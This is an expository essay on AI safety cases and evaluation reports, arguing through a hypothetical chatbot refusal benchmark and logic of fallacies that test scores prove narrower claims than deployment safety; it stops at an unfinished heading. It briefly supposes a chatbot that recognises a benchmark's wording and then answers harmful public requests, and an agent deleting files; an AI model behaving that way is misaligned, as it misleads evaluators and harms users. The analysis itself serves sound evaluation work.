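# When AI safety cases and evaluation reports prove a narrower claim than deployment safety

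## Safety cases, evaluation reports and the conclusions they are meant to support

A safety case is a document in which the developer or operator of a system argues step by step, from evidence, that people can use it safely enough for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have now adopted the idea. AI developers more often publish evaluation reports, which describe the tests they ran on a model and what they conclude from the results. System cards, model cards and risk reports are all evaluation reports in this sense. A developer may use either a safety case or an evaluation report to justify releasing a system, but the evidence in it may strongly support only a narrower conclusion. Logicians call the error of proving a conclusion other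 than the one at issue *ignoratio elenchi*, or irrelevant conclusion.

### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. ("Frontier AI" means general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence.)

The objectives define what "safe enough" means. In the paper's example, a system fails if it has an annual chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The top-level claim is the conclusion the whole argument must support, typically that the system meets its objectives in the setting where people will use it. The arguments break that claim into smaller ones that together would imply it, and give reasons why the evidence suffices for each. Evidence can be almost anything observable, such as test results,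 mathematical models, expert judgement or records of a company's emergency plans.

Scope is the easiest part of a safety case to overlook. Here the developer describes the system and its safeguards, who will have access and how, and which changes would require a new safety case. The developer also states how long the case remains valid and what it assumes, for instance that a safeguard resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get around it). An argument that holds for one scope may fail for another. The scope for general-purpose AI tends to be very wide, and Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody can assess every risk scenario individually.

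A safety case should be about outcomes. "We followed the standard" and "we tested with the best methods available" describe a product and a process, so neither will do as a top-level claim. Bloomfield and Bishop (2010), whose firm drafted the safety-case requirements in Britain's defence standards, summarise this rule in *Safety and Assurance Cases* as "What has been achieved not how hard you have tried". The developer bears the burden of proof, so a reviewer presumes the system unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

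Buhl and colleagues accept that early safety cases for AI may set objectives in terms of something only indirectly related to risk, such as a capability threshold, and move towards direct measures of risk as methods improve. Such objectives rely on a proxy property, which a test measures directly and the tester uses as a stand-in for the property that matters. Using a proxy is not wrong in itself, and a young field may have little else to measure. But an objective stated in terms of a proxy gives a weaker top-level claim, and anyone who later relies on the safety case has to remember that.

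### Where the practice came from

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, in the UK nuclear industry. Risktec's *Regulatory reform*, a short history from a consultancy, also traces the concept to the Nuclear Installations Act of that year. But Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* dates the first compulsory safety cases to 1984 UK regulations on industrial accident hazards. These dates need not conflict, since a practice can develop under a licensing law long before a regulation explicitly requires it.

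Safety cases spread in large part because of accidents. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform on 6 July 1988 killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry into it produced 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) recounts that the first was to require operators by law to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations requiring this took effect in May 1993. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the use of safety cases in six UK industries (automotive, civil aviation, defence, nuclear, petrochemical and railways) and found that their history was closely tied to well-known disasters.

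Safety cases replaced prescriptive regulation, in which the regulator specified how to build and run a system and the operator complied. Bloomfield and Bishop describe two problems with the prescriptive approach. An operator who had carried out every required action had met its legal duty, so if an accident followed, the blame fell on the rules. The rules were also based on past experience and became outdated where technology moved quickly. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator argues, in whatever way suits its system, that it has met the goal. This is more flexible, but because the operator chooses the argument, a reviewer now has to judge whether it supports the intended conclusion, which was not necessary with a checklist.

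On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's original manufacturers had produced a safety case, which concluded that it was safe. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, told a nuclear industry conference in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that 40% of the risks in the safety case remained open or without proper mitigation, including the fatal one. He called the result "paper safety". The safety case failed because it left a hazard open, which is a different fault from testing the wrong property. But its conclusion was still much broader than the work supporting it, and the document presented that conclusion as supported to the officials who signed it off. Haddon-Cave endorsed a modest remedy from two York academics, John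 McDermid and Tim Kelly, who proposed that safety cases should argue that the risks are under control rather than that the system is safe.

Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think safety cases are effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way.

Safety cases came to AI in 2024, with the paper by Buhl and colleagues and another by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors. Feakins and colleagues trace the influence of both papers. The UK's AI Security Institute set up a research programme on safety cases, and its staff wrote trial versions. Anthropic and Google DeepMind added safety cases to their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies developers use to assess and reduce risk.

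Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition of safety engineering, criticize the safety cases written for AI. Safety engineers build a case from the first design through to decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues say that AI safety cases mostly begin at the decision to deploy and rest on the developer having found nothing wrong in tests. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and the fact that test aircraft did not crash is only one part of the argument. The criticism is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who do ask developers to start the case during development and update it after release. But if it is true of most AI safety cases, then they rely more on tests than safety cases in other fields do, and therefore more on the inference from a test result to a claim about safety.

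### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers often set out their reasoning in a layout called Claims-Arguments-Evidence. They break a top-level claim into subclaims, and keep breaking those down until each of the lowest claims is narrow enough for a document or test result to settle. Together, the subclaims under a claim should be equivalent to it in the circumstances of the case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for UK nuclear inspectors, gives a sample top-level claim that it is safe to restart the reactor with its graphite in its present condition and run it at normal power for a given number of years. Some engineers use "argument" to mean the chain of subclaims, while others use it to mean the extra reasons that justify each link in the chain.

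Bloomfield and Bishop compare the layout of a safety case to the scheme that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958, in which a "warrant" connects the evidence to the claim. Some engineers now write out this connection as a separate "side-claim". Bloomfield and Bishop add that in practice authors seldom make the reasoning explicit, even in industries with long experience of the method. A reader can therefore have a diagram with a claim at the top and a test report at the bottom, but no statement of why the report should support the claim.

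The nuclear guide's questions for inspectors include whether the top-level claim is well matched to the overall safety objective. They also include whether each piece of evidence gives compelling support to its claim, "rather than just information", and whether it matches the real-world situation.

### How an evaluation report differs

An evaluation report need not have this structure. A developer can describe its tests, give the scores, list the safeguards and announce its decision to release without explaining how these fit together. The report usually still contains an argument. Buhl and colleagues remark that system cards arguably already contain "inability arguments", meaning arguments that a model is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Feakins and colleagues also see implicit arguments, for example where a developer presents evidence that a model will not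 produce content relevant to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But readers have to reconstruct the reasoning themselves, and they may do so differently. A full safety case includes an explanation of why the evidence is relevant and sufficient.

A report can show that a developer followed its own safety policy without showing that its model is safe to deploy. Suppose a company has promised in its safety framework to hold back any model above a certain capability threshold, and its report shows that a new model falls below that threshold. According to Buhl and colleagues, this evidence becomes a safety case only if the company also justifies the threshold by explaining why models below it are safe enough to deploy in the way it has chosen.

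An unstated argument may still be sound. A developer that publishes its scores without drawing a conclusion about safety from them has made no error of this kind, even if its report is thin. We would have to survey published reports to find out how often they do draw the broader conclusion.

### A chatbot that refuses 990 requests in 1,000

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests its new chatbot on a refusal benchmark, a fixed set of harmful requests used to measure how often a model refuses. The chatbot refuses 990 of the 1,000 requests. In its evaluation report, the developer gives this score and concludes that the chatbot is safe to release to the public.

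If the testers counted correctly and every request on the list really is harmful, the evidence shows that this chatbot, in the form the testers used, refused 99% of these requests on the days of the test. The conclusion, however, is a deployment-safety claim, meaning a claim that a given system, used by given people in a given setting and period, will keep harm within an acceptable limit. The difference between the two claims, here called the mismatch, has at least seven parts.

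| Respect | What the benchmark result covers | What the conclusion covers |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Refusing a harmful request | Keeping harm within an acceptable bound |
| System configuration | The model with the instructions, tools and filters of the test | The product on sale, including later updates |
| Users and inputs | 1,000 fixed requests, each put once | Anyone at all, including people who rephrase and persist |
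| Setting | A laboratory, where nobody acts on the answers | Homes, schools and offices, where people do |
| Scale | 1,000 requests | Possibly millions of conversations a day |
| Time | The days of the test | Months or years |
| Severity of harm | Every failure counts the same | Anything from an insult to help with a weapon |

The difference in property is the most basic because it would remain even if the others were eliminated. A chatbot could refuse every harmful request and still give a wrong drug dose to a parent who asked in good faith. A refusal score would not reflect this error, because the parent's request did not call for a refusal.

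If the public sends 100,000 harmful requests a day and the 1% failure rate carries over exactly (a generous assumption), the chatbot answers 1,000 of them every day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the answers contain, which the failure rate doesn't measure. The ten failures in the test could all have been crude jokes, or one could have been a usable recipe for a poison, and the rate would be the same.

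Severity shows best how far apart the two claims are. Take the illustrative limit from Buhl and colleagues, a chance below one in ten million per year of an event with 1,000 or more deaths. For a single route to such an event, that of someone seeking the chatbot's help with an attack, the yearly probability is roughly

*N* × *a* × *u*

where *N* is the number of serious requests for such help in a year, *a* is the fraction that the chatbot answers, and *u* is the probability that an answer leads to a mass killing which would not otherwise have happened. The product is a good approximation as long as it is small. The benchmark bears on *a* and on nothing else in the formula, and even there only if serious attackers write requests like those on the list. Let *N* be 100 and let *a* be the 1% from the test. The product is then equal to *u*, and the chatbot stays within the limit only if *u* itself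 is below one in ten million.

Whether the chatbot meets the limit therefore depends on *u*, which the developer did not measure. If the model could give an attacker no useful help, *u* may be so small that the chatbot would meet the limit on this route without refusing any requests. But a refusal rate of 99% may be far too low if the model could help an attacker a great deal. To find out which is the case, the developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as the "human uplift" studies that Buhl and colleagues mention, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help.

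## When a good argument reaches the wrong conclusion

The developer of this chatbot may have made no mistake in its testing or arithmetic and still have proved the wrong thing. Logicians have studied such arguments since Aristotle, and they don't all classify them the same way. The classification matters in practice because a critic who thinks the sample was too small will want more requests on the list, while a critic who thinks refusals were the wrong thing to count will want a different test.

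### Aristotle on refutation

In *On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle writes about a kind of organised debate in which one person defends a thesis and another asks questions, trying to turn the answers into a proof that the thesis is false. Such a proof is a refutation, or *elenchos* in Greek. The Latin phrase *ignoratio elenchi* means ignorance of what a refutation is.

His strict definition requires the questioner to contradict exactly what the answerer asserted. The contradiction must follow necessarily from what the answerer granted, without assuming the point in dispute, and must hold "in the same respect and relation and manner and time" as the original assertion. A questioner who proves that two is not double of three has proved something true but has not refuted the thesis that two is double of one. Likewise, one thing can be double another in length but not in breadth, or double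 today but not tomorrow.

The developer's test had limits of the same sort, and its conclusion dropped them.

Another of Aristotle's examples, in W. A. Pickard-Cambridge's translation, concerns clothing. If the dispute is about a doublet, the proof has to end with the word "doublet" and not "cloak", even if both words mean the same garment. If it ends with "cloak", the conclusion about the doublet is also true, but the questioner hasn't proved it and needs "a further question" to establish that the words are equivalent. The answer to that question is a bridging premise, a statement that connects what someone has shown to what they need to show. Requiring one is pedantic for clothes, because a dictionary would supply it, but a dictionary can't supply the bridging premise a developer needs to get from a refusal score to a limit on harm.

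Aristotle lists ignorance of refutation (*ignoratio elenchi*) as one of thirteen fallacies, but he also says that all fallacies come under it, because each violates some part of the definition of a refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives two readings of this. Ignorance of refutation may be a separate fallacy, in which a good deduction reaches a conclusion other than the contradictory of the thesis. Or it may be an alternative way of sorting the other twelve, which Aristotle seems to favour. That second reading leaves unexplained why anyone would think a refutation had succeeded if it plainly reached the wrong conclusion. *Fallacies* suggests that the questioner could add the denial of the thesis as a last step. The argument then reaches the right conclusion, but its last step commits one of the other fallacies.

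A developer can likewise stop at the refusal score and let readers treat it as an answer to whether the chatbot is safe. Every step of that argument is valid, but it reaches the wrong conclusion, one about refusals rather than safety. If the developer instead adds "so the chatbot is safe to release", the conclusion is about safety but doesn't follow from the score. A critic needs to know which of these the developer has done before naming the error.

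The narrow sense of *ignoratio elenchi* is the useful one here, because a name that applies to every fallacy doesn't help tell one error from another. But Aristotle's explanation of why people fall for the mistake is still useful. He attributes it to "the smallness of the difference": people treat a limit of respect, manner or time as if it added nothing to the meaning, and so grant the statement without the limit. His account seems better than the one in Lander University's *Ignoratio Elenchi*, a modern teaching page that defines the fallacy as proving a conclusion "quite different" from the one required. An obviously different conclusion would fool hardly anyone, but "it refuses harmful requests" is close enough to "it is safe" that a busy reader may take the first as proof of the second.

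### Whately, Mill, Damer and Walton

Richard Whately, whose 1826 textbook helped revive the study of logic, held that only valid deduction counts as reasoning. He therefore created a class of "material" fallacies for arguments that are valid but still go wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some rest on a premise that the arguer had no right to assume. The others, which include *ignoratio elenchi*, reach a conclusion that follows but is irrelevant.

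Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843) quotes at length Whately's examples of arguments that prove the wrong conclusion. A prosecutor who has to prove that the prisoner committed an atrocious fraud proves only that the fraud was atrocious. Someone who has to show that the poor should get relief in one way rather than another shows only that they should get relief. Whately says arguers sometimes substitute "the particular for the universal". A developer does this if it tests 1,000 requests and claims the result holds for all requests.

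He also noticed that the substitute only has to "answer, practically, the same purpose" as the proper conclusion. The argument can work even if the audience never accepts the missing proposition or puts it into words, so long as they come away in the frame of mind the arguer wants. A page of high scores could reassure a company's board this way, even if it contains nothing about what will happen when people use the product.

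Mill groups *ignoratio elenchi* with ambiguity and begging the question as errors of confusion. In ambiguity the reasoner misunderstands the premises, in begging the question he forgets what they are, and in *ignoratio elenchi* he mistakes the conclusion he has to prove. Mill's example is the critics of Thomas Malthus, who thought they could refute him by pointing to countries where the population had hardly grown. Their facts could be correct without refuting him, because Malthus had said that population increases only to the extent that prudence, poverty and disease do not restrain it.

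T. Edward Damer's textbook *Attacking Faulty Reasoning* calls the error "drawing the wrong conclusion" and classifies it as a fallacy of irrelevant premise, whereas Whately had placed the fault in the conclusion. The difference matters little, because relevance is a relation between premises and conclusion, and an arguer can restore it by changing either one. The developer can collect evidence that bears on harm or narrow its claim to fit the evidence it has.

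Douglas Walton and John Woods thought that each fallacy needed a logic suited to it. For *ignoratio elenchi* they proposed relatedness logic, in which a conditional holds only if its two halves are related in subject matter. This would rule out an argument that the chatbot is safe because it is popular. It seems too coarse to rule out the same conclusion drawn from the refusal score, because refusing harmful requests and avoiding harm are related subjects. Walton's later work, which looks more useful here, distinguished several types of dialogue, such as persuasion, inquiry and negotiation, each with its own standards. On a view like that, judging whether a statement is relevant requires knowing the purpose of the exchange. A refusal score may be exactly what a researcher wants in an inquiry into how models respond to certain prompts, but far from enough to settle a dispute over whether to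 release the product.

### The chatbot argument in numbered steps

The developer's argument for its narrow conclusion runs as follows.

1. The benchmark consists of 1,000 requests, all of them harmful.
2. The testers put each request to the chatbot once.
3. The chatbot refused 990 of them.
4. Therefore, the chatbot refused 99% of the harmful requests in the benchmark when the testers put them to it.

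An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. This one is valid, since line 4 is only arithmetic on the lines above it. Now leave the premises as they are and replace line 4 with the deployment-safety claim:

4*. Therefore, the chatbot will keep harm within the acceptable limit while the public uses it over the coming year.

The new argument is invalid if all its evidence could be true while its conclusion is false. This could happen if the chatbot has learned to recognise the benchmark's blunt wording, and so refuses 990 of the 1,000 benchmark requests. Members of the public word their requests differently, and the chatbot answers most of them. Some of the answers are dangerous, and within a year the harm passes the limit. Lines 1 to 3 don't rule this out, so the argument is invalid. The narrow conclusion does follow from the evidence, because nothing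 the chatbot does after release changes the fact that it refused 99% of the benchmark requests.

The critic has to give a counterexample to the particular argument, meaning a case in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. Pointing out that the argument has an invalid form isn't enough, because valid arguments have invalid forms too. "All humans are mortal, Socrates is human, so Socrates is mortal" is valid, but it also has the invalid form "P, Q, so R". The philosopher Gerald Massey pressed this point against the whole theory of fallacies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that the only systematic way to prove an argument invalid is to show that its premises are true and its conclusion false. Hansen (2024), in *Notes to Fallacies*, adds that Govier and Johnson have questioned how much this matters for everyday arguments. It matters little here, because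 the critic of the chatbot gives a counterexample while keeping the meaning of every line fixed, which is all that invalidity requires.

However, almost every argument from experience fails this test. An engineer who has inspected a bridge thoroughly cannot rule out every possible world in which it collapses tomorrow. If failing the test were enough to reject a safety argument, nobody could write a good one. The test is more useful for finding what the argument leaves open. Once the critic has described a world in which the chatbot does too much harm, the developer can present its evidence that the actual world is different. For the world above, that evidence might be tests that use requests in the public's own words. If the developer has no such evidence, the critic has found a real gap, unless the world is far-fetched, such as one in which the chatbot becomes malicious every leap year.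 The developer can reasonably ignore a world like that.

### Four diagnoses

The diagnosis of *irrelevant conclusion* fits if the developer stops at line 4 and uses it to answer whether the chatbot is safe to release. If the developer goes on to line 4*, three other diagnoses are plausible.

One is that the argument is an enthymeme, meaning that it has an unstated premise. People leave premises out all the time, usually because they are too obvious to mention, and a fair reader tries to supply them. The missing one here would be:

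B. Any chatbot that refuses at least 99% of the requests in this benchmark will keep harm within the acceptable limit while the public uses it over the coming year.

Adding B makes the argument valid, so line 4* now follows. But anyone can make any argument valid by adding the premise that if the existing premises are true, so is the conclusion. The argument now depends on whether B is true, and the developer has given no reason to think it is. Aristotle observed that stating a missing premise is sometimes enough to show that it is false. That may be the case here, since it is hard to imagine a developer publishing B under its own name.

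A milder bridging premise would be easier to defend, for instance that chatbots with such scores usually keep harm within the limit. But it would make line 4* probable at best, and it would still need evidence, presumably from chatbots already in use. The enthymeme diagnosis helps by giving both sides a definite premise to argue about, though the critic has to guess which premise the developer had in mind.

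Hasty generalisation is another candidate. The UNC Writing Center defines it as drawing a conclusion about a whole group from an inadequate sample, usually one that is atypical or too small. The sample here is more likely to be atypical, because somebody wrote or selected the requests instead of drawing them at random from real conversations, which hadn't happened yet. Its size matters less. If the 1,000 requests were a random sample of all the harmful requests people will send, and the chatbot behaved after release as it did in the test, the true refusal rate would very probably lie between about 98% and 99.5%.

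But hasty generalisation explains only part of the failure. Suppose the developer could test the chatbot on every harmful request the public will ever send, and it refused 99% of them. The developer would no longer be generalising from a sample, but still wouldn't know how much harm to expect. More data of the same sort would fix a hasty generalisation, so if it would leave the question open, the developer has measured the wrong property.

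The last diagnosis is equivocation, in which a word changes its meaning between one line of an argument and another. The word "safe" lends itself to this:

1. A chatbot that refuses harmful requests is safe.
2. This chatbot refuses harmful requests.
3. Therefore, this chatbot is safe to release.

In the opening line, "safe" means little more than "inclined to refuse", which makes the line true by definition. In the conclusion, it means that harm will stay within an acceptable limit. Mill describes this sort of case as one where there is evidence, "but to a different point". The original argument from the benchmark does not equivocate in this way, because the word "safe" appears nowhere in its premises. The equivocation enters when somebody calls the test a safety benchmark and the result a safety score, since a chatbot that scored 99% for safety sounds very much like one that is 99% safe.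 A reader can check for it by replacing "safe" with its definition wherever it occurs and seeing whether the argument is still persuasive.

"Refuses harmful requests" has a similar fault. It is true of the requests on the list, but the argument treats it as true without qualification. Aristotle counted this as a separate fallacy, which later logicians called *secundum quid* ("in a certain respect"). The Stanford entry illustrates it with spruce trees, which have green foliage but are not green all over.

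These diagnoses can overlap. An equivocation may hide an irrelevant conclusion, and a critic may supply a bridging premise that is itself a hasty generalisation. Anyone who counts fallacies in real documents, as Greenwell and colleagues did with safety cases, has to choose between labels for each passage, so two careful readers may well arrive at different counts. The enthymeme diagnosis is probably the most helpful to a developer that wants to repair its argument, because it identifies a missing premise that somebody can investigate.

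### Irrelevant or insufficient?

Calling the refusal score irrelevant to safety is usually an exaggeration. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, who published the textbook *Logical Self-Defense* in 1977, replaced the requirement that an argument be valid with the requirements that its premises be relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, irrelevant premises give the conclusion no support, while insufficient premises give it some support but not enough.

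Probability makes this more exact. The encyclopedia also describes the work of Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, who measure the strength of an argument by how probable the evidence makes the claim, using Bayes' theorem. Applied to the chatbot, the theorem gives

*P*(safe | score) / *P*(unsafe | score) = [*P*(safe) / *P*(unsafe)] × [*P*(score | safe) / *P*(score | unsafe)]

where "safe" means that the deployment-safety claim is true and "score" means that the chatbot refused at least 99% of the benchmark. The left side is the odds that the chatbot is safe, once the score is known. The first bracket on the right is the odds beforehand. The second compares how often safe and unsafe chatbots would achieve such a score, and the whole question of relevance turns on it. If it equals 1, the score leaves the odds where they were and is irrelevant. If it is greater than 1, the score is relevant, though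 it may still be insufficient.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of safe chatbots would reach the score, and so would 60% of unsafe ones. The second bracket is then 1.5. Someone who began with even odds should now put the probability that the chatbot is safe at 60%, which is higher than before but too low to justify releasing it to the public. If the chatbot had instead scored below 99%, the probability would have dropped from 50% to 20%, because only 10% of safe chatbots fall short, against 40% of unsafe ones. In this example, a bad score would be a stronger reason to hold the chatbot back than a good score is to release it.

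Results that are insufficient individually can also add up. Twelve independent results that each multiplied the odds by 1.5 would take even odds past 99 to 1. Irrelevant results would not change the odds, however many the developer collected. But scores on twelve refusal benchmarks would not be independent, because a chatbot that does well on one will tend to do well on the others for the same reasons. The later scores therefore add much less than the first.

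Critics can fairly call the evidence "irrelevant" in at least two cases. The first is when developers have trained all their chatbots so thoroughly on requests of this kind that safe and unsafe chatbots score equally well. The second is when the claim concerns a harm that has nothing to do with refusing requests. For example, knowing that an AI agent refuses requests for poison recipes is almost no help in predicting whether it will delete a company's files while carrying out an ordinary instruction. In most other cases, critics should call the evidence "insufficient" and explain what is missing.

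### When the developer claims only what it proved

A developer may reply that it never said the chatbot was safe, and that it only reported a refusal rate on a named benchmark and listed the test's limits. If so, has it committed a fallacy?

Proving a narrower claim is not in itself a fallacy. *Fallacies*, a textbook chapter from the University of Minnesota, gives the example of an argument for intelligent design in nature. If it is offered as a full answer to whether an all-powerful and all-good God exists, the argument misses the point even if it is sound, because the designer might have been a committee, or evil. The same argument is unobjectionable if the speaker says openly that it only advances the discussion, since the fault lies in giving the impression that the question is settled. The chapter also warns against finding the fallacy everywhere, because a conclusion worded differently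 from the question may still address what matters.

Readers may widen the claim themselves. If the developer has prominently stated the claim's limits and a journalist leaves them out and writes that the chatbot is 99% safe, the error is the journalist's. An official who approves the product because of that headline makes the same error.

The developer bears more of the blame the more it encourages the wider reading. For example, it might put the limits in an appendix and the score under a large heading about safety. The report could then give a false impression even if every sentence were accurate, which is the effect Whately described. How much blame the developer deserves is partly a matter of judgement and depends on what a reasonably careful reader would conclude. The case is clearer if the developer cites the refusal score when asked why it released the chatbot, because it is then using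 the score as a reason to believe that release was safe, whatever its report said.

Whether an argument needs to establish deployment safety depends on the kind of document. A developer that submits a safety case proving only a refusal rate, and says so, commits no fallacy, but it has not yet shown that the system is safe to deploy. A technical paper on refusals doesn't have to show this.

### A bad argument can have a true conclusion

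The critic can make a similar mistake. After showing that the refusal score does not establish that the chatbot is safe, he may conclude that it is unsafe. Logicians call it the argument from fallacy when someone concludes that a claim is false because an argument for it was fallacious.

The counterexample test shows that the critic's argument is invalid. The developer could rely entirely on the model's refusal score, and so argue as badly as the critic says, while the model knows too little to help anyone do serious damage and the public uses it for years without much harm. The critic's premises would then be true and his conclusion false. He has also committed the fallacy of irrelevant conclusion, because he has shown that the developer's argument is bad when he needed to show that the chatbot is unsafe. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this distinction when it judged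 a developer's conclusion probably true but the evidence for it inadequate.

Because the developer bears the burden of proof, a reviewer can refuse approval when the argument in a safety case fails, even without evidence that the chatbot is dangerous. She may also reasonably become a little more doubtful that the chatbot is safe, since a developer with better evidence would probably have used it. How much more doubtful depends on how hard the developer looked for such evidence and whether it had reasons, such as trade secrets or security, to withhold some of it.

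## How assurance engineers connect a test result to a safety claim

Assurance engineers have to convince a regulator or a customer that a system is safe enough, and they often see arguments that lack the kind of premise the chatbot's developer left out. They want a safety case to state the premise, justify it and record the doubts about it. Stating the premise doesn't make it true, but it lets a reviewer see where the argument could fail.

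### Substitution and side-claims

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter version of Claims-Arguments-Evidence that allows only five kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, concretion makes a vague claim precise, and calculation works out a value. Evidence incorporation connects a test result or document to a claim it directly supports. Substitution replaces a claim about one property or object with a claim about another. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a report for the British defence sector, the five kinds came from a study of real safety cases.

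The mismatch between a test and a safety claim usually arises at a substitution, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) describe in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* as an argument that property A of model P ensures property B of model Q. A "model" here is any description of the system, from its code to an abstract picture of the product in use. Most substitutions change only the property or only the model. The chatbot's developer changed both the property, from refusing requests to keeping harm within a limit, and the model, from the chatbot under test to the product in public use.

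An author who makes a substitution has to add a side-claim that justifies it. If S is the claim about the first property, C the claim about the second and W the side-claim, the step has the form

(*W* and *S*) implies *C*

Logically, W is just another premise. Engineers draw it separately from S, which describes the system, because W is the justification for treating S as a good enough reason to believe C.

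Test evidence therefore needs at least two steps to reach a safety claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call them a claim about "something measured" and a claim about "something useful". One of their examples comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes so that more would survive. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. This damage would have justified armouring the fuselage only if the parts with the most holes were the parts where hits brought planes down. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that engines had fewer holes because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, so he advised armouring the engines.

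Another of their examples uses playing cards. Learning that a card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. It doesn't change the probability that the card is red, even though the ace of hearts is red, because half of all aces are red and so are half of all cards. Similarly, a high refusal score could make the compound claim "the chatbot refuses harmful requests and keeps harm within the limit" more probable merely by supporting its first half. A developer could then mistake the score for evidence that harm stays within the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require separate support for each part.

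For the chatbot that refused 990 of 1,000 requests, the steps from the test report to the deployment-safety claim might look like this. Each row depends on the one above it.

| Claim | Side-claim needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| The chatbot refused 990 of the 1,000 requests | The graders could tell refusals from answers, and the report leaves out no runs |
| The product refuses about 99% of the harmful requests that the public sends | The list resembles the public's requests, including reworded and repeated ones, and the product matches the version tested |
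| The harmful requests that the product answers lead to an acceptable amount of harm | These answers are few enough and mild enough |
| The product keeps all harm within the acceptable limit over the coming year | Other harms, such as wrong drug doses, fit within the rest of the limit, and nothing important changes during the year |

The benchmark supports only the first row. The bridging premise discussed earlier, that any chatbot with such a score will keep harm within the limit, combined the side-claims in the other three rows. These side-claims are easier to investigate separately because each needs a different kind of work. For example, testers could check the second row by collecting requests from real users, but they would need an uplift study for the third.

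Writing out the steps can also expose a fault in the measurement. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, an analyst uses a report of random tests to support a claim about how rarely a system in a nuclear plant will fail. The measured claim is at first "Passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures don't count, so the analyst changes the claim to N successes in a row with no other failures. A refusal score has a similar weakness if the developer ran the benchmark several times and reported the best run.

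The side-claims make the chatbot argument valid, but it is sound only if they are true, and no diagram can establish that. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a step may need a claim C when the reasoning below it establishes only a similar claim C′. The diagram shows a single box labelled C, so the argument appears to fit together. Their software can check that the boxes connect, but a person has to read the justification to notice that it proves C′ instead.

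*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* often omits side-claims "for conciseness" and warns that a real safety case would have to state and justify them. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes treating the validity of every inference as an explicit warrant, which the argument's author must then justify.

### Defeaters and indefeasible confidence

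A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or a step in an argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For the claim that a chatbot won't help users make poison, this could be a report that it has already given someone a working recipe. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as graders having counted evasive answers as refusals. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound.

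A mismatch between a test and a safety claim is an undercutting defeater, meaning a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the public words its requests differently from the benchmark, the 99% score may be accurate but still not support a claim about public use. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a format for recording doubts, lists a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the claim as one reason to record a doubt.

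In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer attaches a doubt, called a defeater, to the part of the argument it challenges. The claim then normally counts as unsupported, but it does not count as false, even if the defeater turns out to be correct. This keeps the reviewer from concluding that a claim is false because an argument for it is flawed (the argument from fallacy). The developer can refute the defeater, change the argument or the system, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt.

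Bloomfield and Rushby want confidence in the top-level claim to be *indefeasible*, a term from the theory of knowledge. Confidence is indefeasible when people have examined all credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none could change the decision. Small doubts may stay in the safety case if their combined risk is low enough, so ten minor ones may be tolerable when a hundred would not be. Developers can also use this standard to decide when to stop examining doubts.

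This is partly why the two authors want every step to be deductive where possible. If the subclaims support the parent claim without proving it, the step contains an unstated doubt. Stating that doubt as a side-claim gives reviewers something specific to challenge.

The remaining doubt is harder to quantify. Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of an AI safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They expected such confidence to be very hard to achieve for judgements about the future. If the chatbot's developer were 90% confident in each of the four side-claims in the table, and the claims were independent, it could be only 66% confident that all four were true.

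Multiplying confidences in this way means that deleting a subclaim raises the calculated confidence, because it removes a number below 1 from the product. A developer that left out its side-claims would therefore get a better figure than one that stated them. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this problem and calculate confidence only for arguments that reviewers have already judged sound. They no longer recommend the method for general use, and *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) presents a new one. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

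### From a cyberattack to a test score

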